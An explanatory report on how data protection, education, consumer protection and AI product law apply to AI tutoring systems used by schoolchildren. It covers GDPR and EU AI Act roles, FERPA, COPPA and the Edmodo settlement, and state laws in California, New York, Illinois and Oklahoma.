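# Regulation of Children's Data and AI Tutoring Systems in Schools

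## What data does an AI tutor collect, and who answers for it in law?

An AI tutor is software that adapts exercises for a learner, explains material or answers questions. Psychologists were building such programs for research by the early 1980s, and companies later sold them to schools, mainly for mathematics. Large language models, which generate text from patterns in large collections of writing, have since made conversational tutors cheap to produce. In 2024, 37% of lower secondary teachers used AI in their work, according to the OECD (2026). In December 2026, Keierleber reported in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* on efforts across the United States to ban AI in schools, including a campaign by New York City parents for a moratorium.

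Several kinds of law apply to AI tutors. Data protection law governs information about the pupil, while education law governs school records and grades. Consumer protection law restrains companies that mislead families or exploit children's data. The newest rules cover AI products and govern the software itself. The contract between the school and its supplier settles much of what the statutes leave open. Which of these matters most depends on what the tutor collects and what the school does with the results.

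### Three kinds of tutor

In a rule-based tutoring system, people write the teaching in advance. If a pupil adds 1/4 and 2/4 and answers 3/8, the program matches the answer to a common mistake, adding the denominators, and shows the hint an author wrote for that mistake. AutoTutor, an early research system, worked well, but its makers had to write every feedback rule by hand, as Adak, Hazra and colleagues recount in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026). Such a program can work with little data beyond the pupil's current answer.

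Adaptive practice software keeps a running estimate of what the pupil knows and uses it to pick the next exercise. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues, 2026) gives the American products MATHia and ALEKS as examples. MATHia uses Bayesian knowledge tracing, which works with four probabilities for each skill: that the pupil already has it, learns it on a given attempt, slips despite having it, or guesses correctly without it. Suppose the software starts with a 40% chance that a child can add fractions, and assumes a 10% chance of a slip, 20% of a lucky guess and 15% of learning from each attempt. After a correct answer, the estimate rises to (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 75%, and the allowance for learning lifts it to about 79%. After a wrong answer, the same method gives about 22%, even if the child only misread the question.

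Language-model chatbots, such as Khanmigo (from the American nonprofit Khan Academy) and ChatGPT's Study Mode, accept free text and generate a fresh reply each time. Many of them keep no explicit estimate of mastery. Rumble and colleagues rated Khanmigo's estimate as moderate and found none in Study Mode, though they relied on the makers' documentation for the general-purpose products. Of the 88 studies of language-model tutoring that Adak and colleagues coded, only 20 modelled the learner explicitly. That may change, since researchers now use language models to extract estimates of mastery from conversations. For now, a chatbot without such estimates produces fewer formal judgements about a child than an older practice program does, but collects far more revealing material.

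### From the pupil to the hosting company

An 11-year-old's school might use an AI maths tutor that a small company sells under its own name. The company runs the tutor on another company's language model and stores its files on servers rented from a hosting company.

Children often sign in to an AI tutor through a single sign-on service such as Google or Clever, which confirms a user's identity to many programs. On its help pages, Khan Academy treats these services as outside its supply chain, since the school or the user chooses them and their own terms apply. The sign-on company may therefore hold a child's login details before the child starts using the tutor.

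The tutoring company receives the child's answers and the time each one took. Software also collects data in the background. The AI notice from Instructure (2025), which makes the Canvas learning platform, lists browser type, operating system, internet address and time of visit, as well as whatever the user types or uploads. *We'll Fix It Later* (Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) lists grades, device identifiers and disability records among the data that school software holds. The tutoring company also estimates the child's mastery from the answers and shows the teacher this estimate, which neither the child nor the school supplied.

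When a pupil types a question, the tutoring company typically sends it to the model company with added instructions and some of the earlier conversation, and the model company returns a reply. Khan Academy's published list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle personal data on its behalf, includes five for AI features: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft Azure's OpenAI service and OpenRouter. A parent cannot tell from the list which of the five receives a particular child's question.

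A tutoring company can remove names before sending students' text to a language model. The developers of the programming tutor in *INSIDE the Student's Mind* (2026) removed student IDs and email addresses, and arranged that the model companies would neither retain the data nor train on it. Removing names protects a conversation less well than a gradebook because, according to *ITAS* (2026), what a student asked, got wrong or admitted not understanding can identify the student without a name. For example, a local reader could identify a pupil who mentions that her mother teaches Year 4 at the same school.

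AI tutors that use speech also collect voice recordings, and European and American law define biometric data differently. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, a recording of an identifiable child is personal data, but it yields "biometric data" only when technical processing allows the speaker to be uniquely identified. The American definition of a biometric record covers measurable characteristics that can be used for automated recognition, and its examples include voiceprints and handwriting.

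A hosting company usually stores this data. Nair and Greenstadt interviewed 12 people who work in or with education technology, and two interns at start-ups described leaving storage to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. Developers relied on the cloud company's default settings, schools on the vendor's documents, and families on the school. This seemed reasonable to each group, but nobody had the specific job of protecting privacy. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this pattern is.

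The company whose name appears on an AI tutor may not be the one that holds the data. Khanmigo Lite carries Khan Academy's name but runs inside ChatGPT, and Khan Academy states that it receives no names, email addresses or other identifying information from people who use the tool.

### Who holds which legal role

Under European data protection law, a controller "determines the purposes and means" of using personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The school is normally the controller and the tutoring company its processor. These roles depend on what each party does, whatever the contract calls them, so a tutoring company that starts using the chats for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. This division assumes that the school has real power to decide, which many schools lack. In its guidelines on children's data in education, the Council of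 Europe (2020) observed that companies often own the digital infrastructure of state schooling and can lock schools into their products.

The EU AI Act, which regulates AI products, uses different roles. Under *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The tutoring company is a provider even though it did not build the underlying model, and the school is a deployer. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change either definition.

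In the United States, the federal Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) protects education records. eCFR's *What definitions apply to these regulations?* currently defines these as records that relate directly to a student and are maintained by a school or "a party acting for" it. Chat logs that a vendor stores for a school fit that definition. The school may share such records without parental consent under the school official exception. The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* explains that an outside company qualifies only if, among other conditions, it does work that the school would otherwise give to employees and the school directly controls how it handles the records.

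| Organisation | GDPR | EU AI Act | FERPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | Controller | Deployer | Educational institution |
| Tutoring company | Processor | Provider of the tutor | School official, if it meets the conditions |
| Model company | Processor further down the chain | Provider of the general-purpose model | May receive records only on the school's behalf, unless a parent consents |
| Hosting company | Processor further down the chain | Usually none | May receive records only on the school's behalf, unless a parent consents |

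### Why consent is a weak basis

Under the GDPR, consent to data processing must be "freely given", but a pupil cannot freely decline work set by a teacher in a school the child is legally required to attend. If a parent refuses consent, the child may have to sit apart and do a worksheet. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe warn that consent may be invalid where a public authority holds power over an individual, especially when that individual is a child, and that another legal basis is more likely to be valid for routine processing. For a state school, that basis is often its public task of educating children.

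In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to obtain a parent's consent before collecting personal data online from a child under 13. A school can consent in the parent's place if the data serve educational, not commercial, purposes, according to K-12 Dive. This practice, known as school authorisation, is based on guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which did not include it in its amended rule, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025). School authorisation means teachers don't have to collect consent from each parent, but it doesn't give families more choice.

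The FTC has put more weight on limits that apply regardless of who signs. *Schoolwork Without Surveillance* (2022), by the American privacy group EPIC, quotes the agency's view that children should not have to "forfeit their privacy in order to do their schoolwork". The same FTC statement stressed the ban on requiring children to hand over unnecessary data to take part, and the limits on what companies may do with data after collecting it.

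### Four risks, and the law that addresses each

Student data can leak to outsiders, as happened in the 2024 incident at PowerSchool, a supplier of school records software, which affected tens of millions of records. Data protection law requires the data to be kept secure. For riskier uses in Europe, it also requires an impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people before the system goes into use. The contract can add a deadline for notifying the school of a leak. Nair and Greenstadt audited the public policies of 48 platforms and found only generic language on accountability and breaches in 73% of them. They counted only documents within a click or two of the homepage, so a school's own contract may promise more.

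**Commercial use.** The company already has the data and may want to use it to advertise, sell information or develop other products. Some of the people Nair and Greenstadt interviewed said data collection was part of what made a product valuable. The main legal limits on commercial use come from consumer protection law in the United States and data protection law in Europe. Schools supplement these laws with a data privacy agreement, a contract that sets what a vendor may do with their data. On enforcement, *Who controls children’s education data?* (2022), a study of the United Kingdom, found a looser regime for education companies than for the data that the government requires schools to collect.

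**Wrong judgements.** An AI tutor can misjudge a child even when its data is secure. Besides the misread question, Adak and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which the software's list of skills is wrong or too coarse, so its estimates agree with each other but mislead the teacher. In Europe such an estimate is very probably profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person. The GDPR's examples of profiling include performance at work but not at school, though the list is not exhaustive. AI product rules cover the quality of the system before and during use, while education law determines how schools award marks and how families contest them.

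**Influence on the child.** Pupils may rely on a chatbot and learn less, or trust it too much. Among educators interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), the most pressing privacy concern was that pupils might tell a chatbot about abuse instead of telling a teacher who could intervene. Data protection law is poorly suited to this risk, since a company can handle a child's data lawfully while the child gets no help. AI product rules and consumer protection law are better suited because they can cover a product's design and marketing, and education authorities can restrict its use in class.

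### The example tutor in four versions

The school's maths tutor could take four forms, and small changes in what it does alter the law that applies.

In version A, the software only gives practice feedback. It marks exercises, offers hints and uses its estimate of the pupil's mastery to choose the next problem. Teachers call this formative evaluation, which means assessment meant to help a pupil learn. No grade depends on it, but the child's data still pass through the same companies.

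Version B adds an end-of-unit report, which the teacher consults when deciding grades. The software now contributes to summative evaluation (assessment that counts towards a grade or qualification), and a faulty estimate can end up on the child's record. This affects whether the tutor is a high-risk AI system, which the EU AI Act allows only if it meets set requirements. The answer depends largely on the tutor's intended purpose, which the Act ties to the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. If the vendor advertises the report as an aid to grading, grading is part of that purpose. If the instructions rule out grading and a teacher uses the report for it anyway, the Act has a separate category for this, "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

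Version C uses the webcam to infer whether the child is bored or frustrated. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, so software that detects frustration from the wording of a chat falls outside the definition. The Act also defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because the data need not identify anyone uniquely, so images of a frowning face can count as biometric data under the Act but not under the GDPR.

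In version D the vendor wants to train its models on the pupils' chats. Because this training serves the vendor's own product, it is harder to treat the vendor as a processor in Europe or as a school official in the United States. Instructure states that it does not train its AI models on student data, but it does use information from its AI tools to improve those tools. In a student data agreement from December 2025, OpenAI (2025) promised not to sell student data but reserved the use of de-identified data for any purpose that privacy law allows. Its duty to dispose of student data when the agreement ends does not cover de-identified data. The FERPA rules, as reproduced in EdLaw's *Disclosure conditions, the school-official exception, and redisclosure*, require whoever releases de-identified data to reasonably determine that nobody could identify the student, even by combining several releases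 with other available information. A spreadsheet of scores can meet that standard more easily than a term of chats in which an 11-year-old mentions a brother, a swimming club and the street where they live.

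## What may a US school hand to a vendor under federal law?

Two federal statutes govern most of the data that passes between an American school and an AI tutoring company. FERPA (1974) limits what a school may disclose from its pupils' records, and COPPA (1998) limits what a company may collect online from children under 13. Both apply when an 11-year-old uses an AI maths tutor, but they place duties on different parties, so a school can comply with FERPA while its vendor breaks COPPA. State laws add other duties.

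### Whom FERPA binds

Under *34 CFR Part 99*, the U.S. Department of Education's regulations implementing FERPA, the Act covers every part of any school or education agency that receives funds from one of the department's programmes. This includes almost all public schools. The Act does not cover a private school that receives no such funds, even if its pupils get non-monetary benefits from a federal programme.

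Parents hold the rights under FERPA until the child turns 18 or starts college. A school normally needs a parent's signed and dated consent before it discloses identifiable information from a child's records, and the form must specify the records, the purpose and the recipient. Collecting these forms for every piece of classroom software would be slow, so schools rely on exceptions. One covers directory information, such as a name, email address or grade level, whose disclosure would not generally be harmful. A school may release these details if it has publicly listed what it treats as directory information and given parents a chance to refuse. A school could use this exception to give a vendor a class list for setting up accounts, but not to share the answers children type into the software.

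### Are a tutor's chat logs education records?

A log kept under a pupil's account clearly relates to that pupil. It is harder to decide whether the school, or a company acting for it, "maintains" the log, as the definition also requires. The Supreme Court considered that word in *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), in which a parent argued that peer grading, where pupils mark one another's papers, disclosed education records without consent.

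The Court disagreed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026), the Court took "maintain" to suggest a file in a school records room or "on a permanent secure database". A child marking a neighbour's quiz does not keep records as a registrar does. But the Court held only that marks on pupils' papers fall outside FERPA until the teacher collects and records them, and it left open whether FERPA covers them afterwards. The department and several lower courts have since treated recorded grades as education records.

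A vendor could argue that a chat with a tutor is more like the quiz paper than the registrar's file, because the software uses the child's answer to pick the next hint and nobody files it. That argument is fair if the tutor discards the conversation when the session ends, and perhaps if a model company holds a copy briefly, but it is weak if the tutor stores every exchange where the teacher can open it a month later. The regulations define a record as information recorded in any way, including on computer media. They exempt a teacher's private notes only if the notes serve as a personal memory aid and nobody except a substitute teacher sees them.

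Courts still find the word "maintained" difficult. Thompson Coburn's *Are Student Emails “Maintained” under FERPA?* (2025) recounts that the Nevada Supreme Court issued an opinion in 2025 on whether schools maintain student emails, withdrew it that June and replaced it in November. The department has adopted a broad reading. In a March 2025 letter, it rejected the idea that schools could withhold "gender plans" from parents by keeping them outside a pupil's official file. It said that everything a school keeps about a pupil is an education record, apart from the statutory exceptions. The same reasoning would prevent a school from withholding chat logs on the grounds that they sit on a vendor's server, though the letter was not about AI.

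Stored logs are therefore very probably education records, so a parent may ask to see them, and the school has at most 45 days to comply. The school must also answer reasonable requests for an explanation, which could include why the software puts a child's mastery of fractions at 79%. While a request to see the records is outstanding, the school may not destroy them, so it needs a way to stop the vendor's automatic deletion.

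A parent who thinks a record is inaccurate or misleading may ask the school to amend it and, if the school refuses, demand a hearing. If the parent loses, they may add a statement of disagreement, which the school must keep with the disputed record and disclose alongside it. A school will find this hard to do if its AI tutoring system has nowhere to attach the statement.

### The school official exception, condition by condition

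The school official exception lets staff see the records they need for their work. In the Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008), the Department of Education extended it to contractors, consultants and volunteers who perform functions that a school has outsourced. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* explains that the legal basis for this extension is that these outsiders are "acting for" the school. A vendor does not qualify merely by selling a product to schools or families.

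The U.S. Department of Education sets four conditions for sharing student records with an outside company under FERPA's school official exception. One is that the company does work the school would otherwise use its own employees to do. An AI tutor should easily meet this condition, because teachers and classroom assistants ordinarily mark practice exercises and give hints. The exception would not cover the same company using the records to sell holiday courses to parents.

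The school must also have direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records. The regulations do not define direct control or expressly require a written contract to establish it. By contrast, when a school shares records with an organisation that studies ways to improve teaching, the regulations require a written agreement that states the purpose and duration and sets a deadline for destroying the data. A school that accepts a tutoring company's standard terms online may therefore satisfy FERPA, but its claim to direct control seems weak if the company can change those terms whenever it likes.

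The company may use the records only for the purpose for which the school disclosed them, and it generally may not pass them on without a parent's consent. It may share them on the school's behalf, for example by sending a pupil's question to a model company, if the further disclosure also fits an exception and the school records the additional recipients and their reasons for needing the data. Another provision excuses schools from recording disclosures to school officials, so it is unclear whether a school must list every model company behind a tutor. A school should keep the list anyway if it wants to be able to tell a parent where a chat went.

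Finally, the company must fit the criteria in the school's annual notice to parents, which must define "school official" and "legitimate educational interest". If a district's notice mentions only its own employees, the district cannot use the exception for a tutoring company. The school must also take reasonable steps to limit each official to the records they need. For example, a maths tutor has no obvious need for a pupil's disciplinary file, even if the district's software makes it easy to share the whole record.

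### Why families cannot sue, and what sanction remains

The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that a family cannot win damages from a school for breaking FERPA. A university employee had overheard a student say that another student, who planned to become a teacher, had committed sexual misconduct. She investigated and gave his name to the state's teacher certification agency. He found out months later, when the university refused him the character reference he needed. According to the opinion on FindLaw, a jury had awarded him $1,155,000, including $450,000 for the FERPA violation.

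He had brought the FERPA claim under section 1983, the federal statute that lets people sue over violations of their federal rights. The Court found that FERPA's disclosure rules gave him no such right. Congress had written them as instructions to the Secretary of Education, who must not fund schools that have a "policy or practice" of releasing records without consent. That wording concerns a school's general behavior, and a school that substantially complies can keep its funding. Congress had also provided for a federal office to handle complaints. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result, added that FERPA defined education records too vaguely for schools to know when they could reveal information, and that this was a reason to leave enforcement to one expert agency. Two justices dissented.

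A parent can still complain to the department, normally within 180 days of learning of the violation. If the department finds one, it tells the school what to change and allows a reasonable time to do so voluntarily. It may withhold payments, seek a cease-and-desist order or end the school's eligibility for funds only if the school does not comply in that time. Education Week (2002) reported shortly before the Gonzaga decision that no district or college had ever lost federal money under the Act, because schools usually agreed to change their practices.

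The threat can still be effective. In August 2026, Topeka Public Schools in Kansas signed an agreement with the department over its gender identity policies, although it denied breaking the law. The district said it signed to preserve its federal funding and avoid the cost of litigation (The Bruman Group, *The Federal Update*, 2026). Two other Kansas districts refused to sign, and the department said it would work with the Justice Department on enforcement. Walsh (2026), in *Trump Admin. Turns to Student Privacy Laws in Gender Identity Fights*, reported that federal officials were increasingly citing student privacy laws in such disputes. The department's annual letter that August also raised concerns about disclosure to contractors, but the cases it was pursuing were about what schools withheld from parents.

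FERPA has one sanction aimed at vendors. If the Department of Education finds that a company improperly passed on students' records, the school or district that supplied them must deny the company access to such records for at least five years. Other schools and districts are not bound by the ban, so a company with hundreds of customers might lose only one. A company that misuses the records internally, without passing them on, breaks the conditions of the exception but does not clearly trigger the ban.

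### COPPA and the school's power to consent

COPPA applies to the vendor if it runs a commercial website or online service that is aimed at children under 13 or that knowingly collects their personal information. It does not cover most nonprofits. Before collecting a child's personal information, the company must send the parent a direct notice of what it collects, uses and discloses, and obtain verifiable parental consent. The consent method, such as a signed form, a card payment or a photo ID check, must be reasonably likely to establish that the person agreeing is the child's parent. The company must also let parents review and delete the data.

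If a tutoring company had to get consent from every family, one unanswered email could keep a child out of a lesson. The FTC addressed this problem in 1999, in the statement accompanying its first COPPA rule. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), filed against the education company Edmodo, describes two roles that the statement allows a school to play. The school may consent as the parents' agent, which is called school authorisation, or it may act as an intermediary and collect consent from the parents. As an agent, the school can consent only to educational uses, and only after the company has told the school about its data practices.

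### How far school authorisation reaches: the Edmodo case

Edmodo ran a platform where teachers could hold online classes, set quizzes and message pupils. Any teacher could open a free account without involving the school, and districts could pay for a subscription. The company estimated that about 600,000 American children under 13 used the platform in 2020. It collected their names, email addresses and device identifiers, and used the identifiers to show advertisements on the free version.

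The complaint, which the Justice Department filed for the FTC in May 2023, gives two reasons why schools had not validly authorised this. The first was poor notice. Teachers signing up saw small print linking to the terms of service and privacy policy, but they did not have to open either document. Both mixed information about data practices with unrelated matters such as intellectual property. Districts that paid for the subscription received no direct notice either.

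The other reason was the advertising, which a school cannot authorise on a parent's behalf. Edmodo's advertisements were contextual, meaning they did not depend on a profile of the child. The COPPA rule ordinarily treats contextual advertising as part of running a website. The FTC's position was therefore strict, since a practice that might need no parental consent on a children's games site can prevent a school from approving a classroom product.

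In its terms, Edmodo also made teachers "solely responsible for complying with COPPA" and told them to get written consent from every parent. It promised a sample permission slip but didn't link to one, the FTC noted in its guidance to businesses. The agency alleged that shifting the work to schools in this way was an unfair trade practice, a claim it said it had never before made about a company's dealings with schools.

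The company settled. Under the order in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), Edmodo may rely on school authorisation only if it has a written agreement that does the following:

- limits the use of personal information to educational purposes
- describes all the information that Edmodo collects, and how it will use and disclose it
- gives the school a link to the company's online privacy notice and recommends that the school publish it
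- has a school employee confirm, with name and title, that they have authority to consent
- places the information under the school's direct control

The order defines direct control as the school's ability to review a child's information, stop further use or collection, and have the company delete it. That is more precise than anything in the FERPA regulations, which use the same phrase. Edmodo must also delete children's data within a year of the end of its agreement with a school, unless the school asks for a different period. It must destroy any models or algorithms it built with data collected without valid consent.

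The practical effect on Edmodo was small, because it had already closed its American service in 2022 and its $6 million penalty was suspended because it could not pay. Edmodo neither admitted nor denied the allegations. No court tested the FTC's reading of the law at trial, so another company could still dispute it, but the five contract terms are a good guide to what the agency expects.

### What changed in the 2025 amendments

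The FTC amended the COPPA rule in 2025, for the first time since 2013. The changes took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them (FTC, 2025).

Personal information now includes biometric identifiers that allow automated or semi-automated recognition of a person, such as fingerprints, voiceprints and facial templates. The rule already covered recordings of a child's voice, so the amendment matters most for an AI tutor that creates a voiceprint to recognise a pupil and keeps it after deleting the recording.

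**Retention.** The earlier rule already let companies keep children's data only as long as reasonably necessary. The amended rule expressly forbids indefinite retention and requires a written policy that states the purpose of collection, the business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it. The company must publish this policy in its online notice, so a school can compare it with the contract before signing.

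**Security.** A company must have a written security programme, put at least one employee in charge of it, assess the risks at least once a year and test its safeguards. Before giving children's data to another company, it must get written assurances that the recipient will protect the data. For the maths tutor, the recipients include the company that provides the AI model and the hosting company.

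**Separate consent for disclosure.** A parent must be able to agree to the collection and use of a child's data without also agreeing to its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Sending a child's question to a model company to generate the tutor's reply probably counts as integral, but the FTC says disclosure to train AI models does not. The amendments do not explain how a school would make this choice when it consents on parents' behalf.

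### The rule the FTC left unfinished

That gap exists because the FTC dropped a January 2024 proposal to write school authorisation into the COPPA rule, with definitions of a school and of an authorised educational purpose. Later that year the Department of Education said it intended to propose changes to the FERPA regulations, including those on disclosing records to third parties without consent. The FTC decided not to adopt provisions that might conflict with those changes, and said it would keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance.

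Avoiding two incompatible federal rules was a sensible aim, but relying on guidance and settlements also has drawbacks. After the Edmodo settlement, AASA, the association of American school superintendents, noticed that the order defined "school" as an individual school. It warned in *A Wild 48 Hours for Federal Student Privacy* that companies might conclude they needed a contract with every school, or consent from every parent, although the FTC's guidance had referred to contracts with districts. AASA reported in *FTC Decision in EdModo Case Won’t Impact District Operations* that eight national organisations had written to the FTC asking it to include districts and state agencies. The later article's title suggests that the alarm had eased. The 2024 proposal would have settled the point for every company by including districts and state agencies in its definition of a school.

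By late August 2026, the Education Department had still not issued the FERPA changes to which the FTC had deferred, but it said it intended to issue new regulations before the end of the year. The Bruman Group expected the regulations to broaden the definition of an education record, particularly for information about gender identity and sexuality. A broader definition would strengthen the case that chat logs are education records. It would not settle when a school may consent for parents under COPPA, the question the FTC had set aside.

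Congress would have to amend COPPA to cover older pupils, because the statute itself sets the age limit of 13. Bills known as COPPA 2.0 would extend its protection to teenagers under 17. The Senate passed one version in July 2024 as part of a larger package, but the House did not. Senators Edward Markey and Bill Cassidy reintroduced the bill in March 2025.

### Version A under both laws

Suppose an American public school adopts version A, the tutor that only gives practice feedback, for a class of 11-year-olds. Each kind of data needs its own answer:

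| Data | Education record under FERPA? | Personal information under COPPA? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and school email address | Yes, though the school may designate them as directory information | Yes |
| Stored chats and answers | Very probably | Yes, when linked to the child's account |
| Estimate of mastery | Very probably, if stored for the school | Probably not by itself, because the company infers it and does not collect it from the child |
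| Model company's temporary copy of a question | Uncertain, because it may not be "maintained" | Yes, if it includes a name or other identifier |

The school can use this tutor without asking each parent. Under FERPA, the district should check that its annual notice covers contractors, sign a contract that gives the district direct control, and send the company only the records that maths practice requires. Under COPPA, the company must send the district a direct notice, separate from its general privacy policy, get authorisation from someone entitled to give it, and use the children's data only for education. If the company shows advertisements on the practice page, it needs the parents' consent.

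The same tutor is much harder to defend if a teacher finds a free version online and signs up the class without involving the district. The district may never have decided that the company is a school official, and it has no contract that lets it control the records. The teacher may also lack authority to consent for the parents. Under COPPA, the company is responsible for getting valid consent, and having the teacher tick a box does not remove that responsibility.

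COPPA does not protect data collected from a pupil after they turn 13, but FERPA still covers that pupil's records. A district can avoid applying different rules to pupils of different ages by writing the Edmodo terms into its contract for every pupil.

Another federal law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, could apply if the tutor asks personal questions. It restricts school surveys on subjects such as political beliefs, religious practices, family income and criticism of close relatives. The department argues that the law's parental consent requirement covers every survey a school gives, whether or not federal money pays for it. Fraction exercises raise no difficulty, but the law might apply to a tutor that begins each session by asking how things are at home, although it is unclear whether a chatbot's questions amount to a survey.

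## What do US state laws add?

State legislatures have tried to fill gaps in FERPA and COPPA, especially on what a school's contract with a vendor must contain. California restricts what school software companies may do with pupils' data, while New York and Illinois set the terms on which schools may share it. Since 2025, most states have also considered bills on AI in education, and Colorado has passed a law on automated decisions, due to take effect in January 2027.

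### California's limits on companies

California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act of 2014 (SOPIPA) binds companies directly, regardless of what their contracts with schools allow. Analysts at the California State Assembly now call it KOPIPA. The current text, in Counsel Stack's *§ 22584*, covers any company that designed and marketed a website or app for schools and knows that people use it mainly for school purposes. It protects pupils up to the end of high school, so a 16-year-old's chats with an AI maths tutor get the same protection as an 11-year-old's.

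**Targeted advertising.** The company may not show targeted advertisements inside the tutor or use what it learns there to target them elsewhere. For example, it cannot use a child's difficulty with fractions to advertise a holiday maths course to her parents. It may still market the course to parents if it doesn't use pupils' data to do so. Illinois has a similar ban, but its definition of targeted advertising excludes advertisements based only on the page a pupil is viewing. The FTC took a stricter position in the Edmodo case, where it held that schools could not authorise even this kind of contextual advertising.

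A company may not use pupils' data to "amass a profile" of a pupil except for school purposes. An AI tutor may still estimate a pupil's mastery, because the company uses the estimate for teaching and a separate clause protects adaptive learning. The company would break the law if it used the same estimates to identify families likely to pay for private lessons.

**Sale and disclosure.** The company may not sell pupils' information, though a buyer of the whole company may take over the data if it remains bound by the same rules. The company may send a child's question to an AI model provider working on its behalf, but their contract must forbid the provider from using the data for anything else or passing it on, and must require reasonable security.

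A school can require the company to delete data under the school's control. Parents can request deletion themselves only after the child has been out of the district for at least 60 days, and this right does not cover official records that relate directly to a pupil. A company might argue that stored chats are such records, which would leave little data that parents could ask it to delete.

SOPIPA has two large gaps for AI tutors. It lets a company use pupils' information to develop and improve its own product, which could include training AI models. A later California bill, AB 1159, sought to ban such training. SOPIPA also exempts general-audience services, so if a teacher tells pupils to use a consumer chatbot for homework, the law probably does not apply to the chatbot's maker.

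### The contracts that New York and Illinois require

California also has a statute, AB 1584, that requires contracts between vendors and schools to state how they will protect pupil records and comply with FERPA. Contracts that don't meet this requirement can be void, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SOPIPA Curriculum* (2016). New York and Illinois prescribe contract terms in more detail.

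New York's Education Law 2-d, as reproduced in Justia's *Unauthorized Release of Personally Identifiable Information* (2018), requires each school district to publish a parents' bill of rights. It tells parents, among other things, that nobody may sell their child's data and that they may inspect the child's record. Districts must also include it in every contract that gives a vendor student data, with a supplement about that contract. The state's regulations, in Justia's *Bill of Rights for Data Privacy and Security*, repeat the requirement. In Illinois, the General Assembly's *Public Act 101-0516* rewrote the Student Online Personal Protection Act and forbids public schools to give vendors pupils' data without a written agreement.

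| Subject | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The exclusive purposes for which the vendor will use the data | The product or service, and a statement that the vendor is a school official under FERPA and under the school's direct control |
| Types of data | Not among the listed terms | A list of the categories the vendor will receive |
| Subcontractors | How the vendor will make them follow the security rules | No passing on without the school's permission, unless the act allows it |
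| End of use | When the contract expires and what then happens to the data | Deletion or return once the data are no longer needed, within a stated period |
| Accuracy | Whether and how a parent can challenge the data | Not among the listed terms |
| Security | Where the data will be stored, whether the vendor encrypts them, a security plan and staff training | Reasonable measures that meet or exceed industry standards |
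| Cost of a breach | Set by the statute: the vendor repays the district's cost of notifying families | How the school and vendor will share the costs if the vendor is responsible |

In Illinois the school must also post the agreement on its website within ten business days. The parties may black out some terms, but not the types of data, the service or the FERPA statement. The FERPA regulations leave unclear whether a school must keep track of the companies behind a tutor, but in Illinois the vendor must give the school a list of everyone who receives the data and update it twice a year. The school must post the list or a link to it. A parent should therefore be able to find out which model companies may receive a child's questions.

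Illinois law gives a vendor up to 30 days to tell the school after determining that a breach occurred. The school then has up to 30 days to tell parents, so a family could wait two months to learn of the breach.

In Illinois, an agreement signed, amended or renewed on or after 1 July 2021 is void if it lacks the required terms, according to the Illinois Association of School Boards' *Legal Matters*. The rule covers click-wrap agreements, where a user accepts a company's terms by ticking a box. Each school must also decide which employees may make agreements. A teacher who signs up a class for a free AI tutor may therefore create a void contract, but this does not bring back data the children have already typed.

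New York relies on fines and bans. Under the 2018 text, a vendor that fails to report a breach faces a fine of $5,000 or up to $10 for each person whose data it released, whichever is greater, subject to a cap. The state's chief privacy officer can also bar a vendor from a district's data for up to five years after an unauthorised release. If the vendor acted knowingly or recklessly, the ban can cover every district in the state. A statewide ban would hurt a company with many customers in New York more than FERPA's narrower five-year ban.

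### New laws on AI in schools

Counts of state AI bills vary with which bills are included. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed 71 bills in 27 states on 10 June 2026, of which 11 had become law, but it covered only bills on classroom instruction. MultiState (2026) counted 134 bills in 31 states in March, including some on higher education. *AI in K-12 Education* (Ortiz, 2026), a May brief for New Mexico's legislature, reported that 24 states had enacted laws or resolutions since 2025. None of these figures shows how many laws restrict AI tutors, and several of the new laws concern teaching children about AI. Alabama, for instance, now requires a computer science course with AI content for graduation.

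States commonly require school districts to write a policy. Ohio and Tennessee require each district to develop its own, according to MultiState (2026). Idaho's S.B. 1227 requires the state education department to write a framework on privacy, purchasing and transparency, and district policies must agree with it. Maryland's law adds an AI coordinator in every district and supports the evaluation and certification of AI tools. Maryland's approach seems more useful to a small district, which may have nobody able to judge a vendor's security claims. Requiring a policy does not in itself determine whether an 11-year-old may use an AI tutor or what happens to the chats.

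Oklahoma's S.B. 1734 sets firmer limits. Before the 2027–28 school year, districts must adopt a policy covering permitted and prohibited uses, data protection and what families will be told. Parents may opt their children out of AI tools that pupils use directly, without academic penalty. For version A of the example tutor, which only gives practice feedback, the school would need an alternative exercise for any child whose parents object.

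The Oklahoma law also forbids schools to use AI as the primary basis for grading, discipline, placement or other high-stakes decisions. Version B's end-of-unit report could still inform a grade, but the teacher would have to rely mainly on other evidence. It may be hard to tell whether the teacher has done so. A teacher who agrees with the software's report 29 times out of 30 may have used independent judgement or may have stopped checking.

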